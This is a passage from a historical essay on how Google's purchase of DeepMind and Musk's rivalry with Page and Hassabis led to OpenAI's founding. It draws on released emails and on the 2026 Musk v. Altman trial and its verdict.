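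Musk was hardly a neutral overseer either. On 25 May, nearly three months before the meeting, Sam Altman, who ran a programme for start-ups, had emailed him to say he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released through the lawsuit and by OpenAI. That summer Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers to discuss a new laboratory, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI. Hoffman later joined its board.

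This conflict of interest probably did as much to end the oversight board as Musk's low opinion of it. To be useful, the board needed to know DeepMind's plans and how close it was to AGI, but Google could not reasonably share that with someone who was setting up a competitor and would soon try to hire its scientists. The board's failure also reflects badly on Google, because it could have replaced Musk with people who had no stake in the race to build AGI, and Hassabis and Suleyman had meant to choose the members anyway.

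### Whether Musk wanted control himself

Musk says he wanted to keep Page from controlling AGI. He had long argued with Page about the danger, and Page had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. If Musk believed that Page did not much care whether machines replaced people, he had good reason to object to Page owning the most ambitious AGI laboratory in the world. His private messages suggest the fear was real. In a February 2016 email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

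According to Olson, Musk also had a commercial motive. He wanted Tesla to be the first company to make self-driving cars work, and buying DeepMind would have given him an elite team of AI researchers. His remark to Hassabis ruled out only Page, and a purchase paid for in Tesla shares would probably have put DeepMind under Tesla. That would have given one company and one powerful man control of AGI, as the sale to Google did.

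Musk's later actions make it harder to believe that he objected to concentrated power as such. OpenAI says that in 2017 he demanded majority ownership and full control of its planned for-profit company, and left when he did not get them. OpenAI was fighting him in court and had a reason to present him this way, but other evidence also suggests that he wanted control. Isaacson reports that he tried to have OpenAI folded into Tesla. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a scientist Musk had recruited from Google, told him that they all feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator".

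These events came four years after the call from the closet, and Musk may have become more controlling as he grew more afraid of DeepMind. The order of events in 2013 is better evidence of what he wanted then. If Olson is right that he made his offer before Google appeared, he cannot have made it to stop Google, and self-driving cars are the most natural explanation. It seems more likely that he acted only after hearing of Page's plan, in which case fear of Page explains the timing. He probably wanted to protect humanity from Page, but he seems to have assumed, as DeepMind's founders did not, that AGI would be safe if he controlled it.

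## Google's purchase of DeepMind as a motive for founding OpenAI

In December 2015, less than two years after Google bought DeepMind, Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI. On 28 April 2026, Musk was the first witness in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, in a federal court in Oakland, California. He testified that he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said he called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". He told the jury that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he then described the opposite of Google as "an open-source nonprofit".

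He also gave the jury a less personal reason. In 2015, he thought Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with nobody to counterbalance it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google's purchase of DeepMind connects the two reasons. Page's opinions about digital minds mattered because the company he ran had owned the most ambitious AGI laboratory in the world since January 2014.

### The date of the quarrel

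Isaacson places the insult at a birthday party for Musk in the Napa Valley in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, place it at one there in July 2015. In Isaacson's version, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answers that human consciousness is rare and worth protecting, which Page finds sentimental. In the version by Metz and colleagues, Page expects many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and Musk says that the machines would destroy humanity.

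Page had a serious argument. If a machine were conscious, it would be hard to explain why its experiences should count for less just because it wasn't human. Philosophers had long called the same prejudice against animals "speciesism". But this shows at most that digital minds would matter too, which is no reason to let them replace people. The argument also depends on the machines being conscious. If they only behaved as though they were, there might be nobody left to enjoy a world without humans.

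A quarrel in the summer of 2013 could have prompted both Musk's attempt to stop the sale of DeepMind with a counter-bid late that year and the founding of OpenAI. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, as Metz and colleagues report, it came too late to prompt the counter-bid and slightly too late to prompt OpenAI, because Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for a new laboratory on 24 June. In that case, the insult may have strengthened a decision Musk had already made.

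The 2015 date has somewhat better support, because the Tarrytown party that Mallaby describes makes a Napa party in the summer of 2013 less likely. The state of Musk and Page's friendship is little help in choosing between the dates. Page spoke warmly of Musk in 2014, but he also came to SpaceX for the oversight board meeting in August 2015, only weeks after the 2015 date. According to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, Fortune still listed the two in 2016 among business leaders who were secretly best friends.

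Musk and Page may also have had the same argument many times, since Musk often raised the subject when he stayed at Page's house. Musk probably knew what Page thought by late 2013, when he told Hassabis that Page should not control AI, and probably heard the word "speciesist" in 2015. That would explain the counter-bid even if Isaacson's date is wrong. It would also mean that Musk described a long disagreement in court as a single conversation.

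### From Altman's email to the launch

Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that someone other than Google should develop AI first, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran. He thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would receive pay similar to that at start-ups.

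A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Seven to ten people would set out to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and thought it seemed the safest, presumably because no single person or company could dominate if everyone had the technology. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was unclear. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

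Altman's proposal was closer to DeepMind's arrangement than the word "distributed" suggests. DeepMind's founders had also wanted a small board to decide what happened to AGI. The one real advantage of Altman's version was that the foundation would own the technology, whereas Google owned DeepMind's and could ignore the board.

Musk was thinking about DeepMind while he was recruiting for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and later president of OpenAI, testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner on AI with Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman said that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and described Musk as "fixated", according to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman was a defendant, so he had some reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support Brockman's account.

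In November 2015, Musk suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to convey "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase alludes to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which one ring gives its owner power over everyone else. His message is the best evidence that Google's ownership of DeepMind helped motivate OpenAI, because he wrote it privately to an ally more than eight years before he sued, when he had no legal case to support. In the same exchange, he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

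Musk's emails that November fit less well with the story of an open-source nonprofit. He clearly wanted an alternative to DeepMind, but he had not settled on its legal form. On 20 November he told Altman, in a message OpenAI later published, that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In another email that month he asked for an independent nonprofit devoted to AI "distributed widely to humanity".

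Musk testified that Page, a close friend, never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google to a rival. Google had paid heavily for Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, at the auction three years earlier. Musk's testimony suggests that Page ended the friendship over losing Sutskever, not over their years of argument about the end of humanity.

OpenAI filed its founding papers on 8 December 2015 and announced itself three days later. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, according to OpenAI (2024). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Musk's testimony that he eventually gave about $38 million. That is more than seven times what he had put into DeepMind.

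DeepMind apparently tried to keep OpenAI from hiring its team. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman warning that DeepMind was about to try to kill OpenAI by making everyone there "massive counteroffers."

### How Hassabis reacted

According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that Musk, who had been his shareholder, had double-crossed him. When Musk hosted DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX, he had already agreed to Altman's plan for a competitor. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, was also angry when the OpenAI founders' emails came out in 2024. He dismissed most of what they had written about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish". In a statement that The Decoder (2024) published, he said that DeepMind had opened its labs to these people, especially Musk, and "they abused our openness".

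Hassabis also thought OpenAI's plan was unsafe. In January 2016, he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI, which means publishing the code for anyone to use, was "actually very dangerous" and would not magically solve the problem. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and Sutskever.

Sutskever largely agreed with Hassabis. His reply, which OpenAI published, considers a case where AI improves very suddenly and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one. Publishing everything would then help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe version. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. In his view, the "open" in the name meant that everyone would benefit from AI, and OpenAI could keep the science to itself. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's reply.

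Musk sent that reply about three weeks after the launch. It undercuts his later claim that openness was essential to the project, since he had already accepted that OpenAI would one day stop sharing its research. Hassabis had a stake in the argument, because a rival that gave away its work could have hurt Google. But his objection was sound enough that OpenAI's leading scientist accepted much of it.

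### Musk's fear of falling behind

Musk worried about DeepMind even more once he had a laboratory competing with it. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Later that month Musk complained of "extreme mental stress" in an email urging OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. He also compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play on a miniature football field.

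Musk's fear of DeepMind had led him to found OpenAI as a nonprofit, but within a year it also made him question whether a nonprofit could win. By December 2016 he had told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

The other founders came to agree that they needed a profit-making company to pay for computers. In 2017 they spent weeks negotiating with Musk over who would control it. He wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, a go-between. By OpenAI's account, he said on a call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If that is accurate, he wanted the shares partly to fund the settlement he had discussed with Hassabis in 2012.

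Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to perhaps sixteen, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member. Any two of his four appointees could therefore block new members and keep him in control for as long as he liked.

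Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the plan, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They compared this to the dictatorship he feared Hassabis might create. They also admitted that they had neglected the question because they were thinking about their own financial return, and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He had already withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August, during the negotiations.

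The negotiations are convincing evidence for OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted control, but they do not show that his fear of DeepMind was an excuse. Someone who sincerely believes that a rival may soon rule the world has a strong reason to want quick decisions and a trustworthy person in charge. Musk trusted himself, so his fear may have made him push harder for control.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He suggested expanding OpenAI, Tesla's AI work or both. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed far more money, but warned that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He did not want OpenAI to risk destroying the world in a close race. Musk resigned as co-chair of OpenAI in February.

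That year Zilis also begged Musk to slow Hassabis down, saying that there was otherwise a "very low probability of a good future". Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. Zilis passed on rumours that some people at DeepMind distrusted Hassabis so much that they met in a London coffee shop without their phones. The rumours are thin evidence that Hassabis was a would-be dictator. He had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Zuckerberg would not accept an oversight board, and he had warned Musk about AI in the first place. Musk had less reason to think Hassabis evil than to worry about the power that Google's ownership gave to whoever ran DeepMind.

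In an email on 26 December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis. OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name when it published the email, but The Verge quotes an excerpt that includes it.

Musk's prediction depended on OpenAI failing to raise the billions of dollars a year that he said it needed. He was right that it needed the money, but wrong to think it was unlikely to get it without him. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019, went on to raise billions from Microsoft, and has become one of the world's leading AI companies.

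### What the jury decided

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. At the trial, each side said the other could not be trusted with AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that Altman told the court the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI.

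On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal, and he filed in 2024.

The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or why Musk had founded it. They could have believed everything he said about Page and still ruled against him, because the deadline depended on when he could have sued, not on his motives in 2015. The verdict is not evidence of those motives, though the exhibits and testimony remain useful.

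Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* quotes a statement in which Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he might struggle there. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and even if Musk won, the ruling would be about whether he had sued in time.

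### Musk's second thoughts

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had more or less a monopoly on AI at the time. But he said that OpenAI's founding, and the later departure of the staff who started Anthropic, had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". Since everything seemed to lead to acceleration, he said, he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

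Altman's May 2015 email helps explain how this happened. If nobody can stop AI, anyone who distrusts the leading laboratory has a reason to start another, and each new laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry. Musk acted on this reasoning against Google in 2015 and again in 2023, when he started xAI to compete with both Google and OpenAI.

He also told The Economist that he wanted the leading companies to make the race safer by reviewing one another's most advanced models before release, and to start by holding a call every few weeks to discuss safety (Fortune, 2026).
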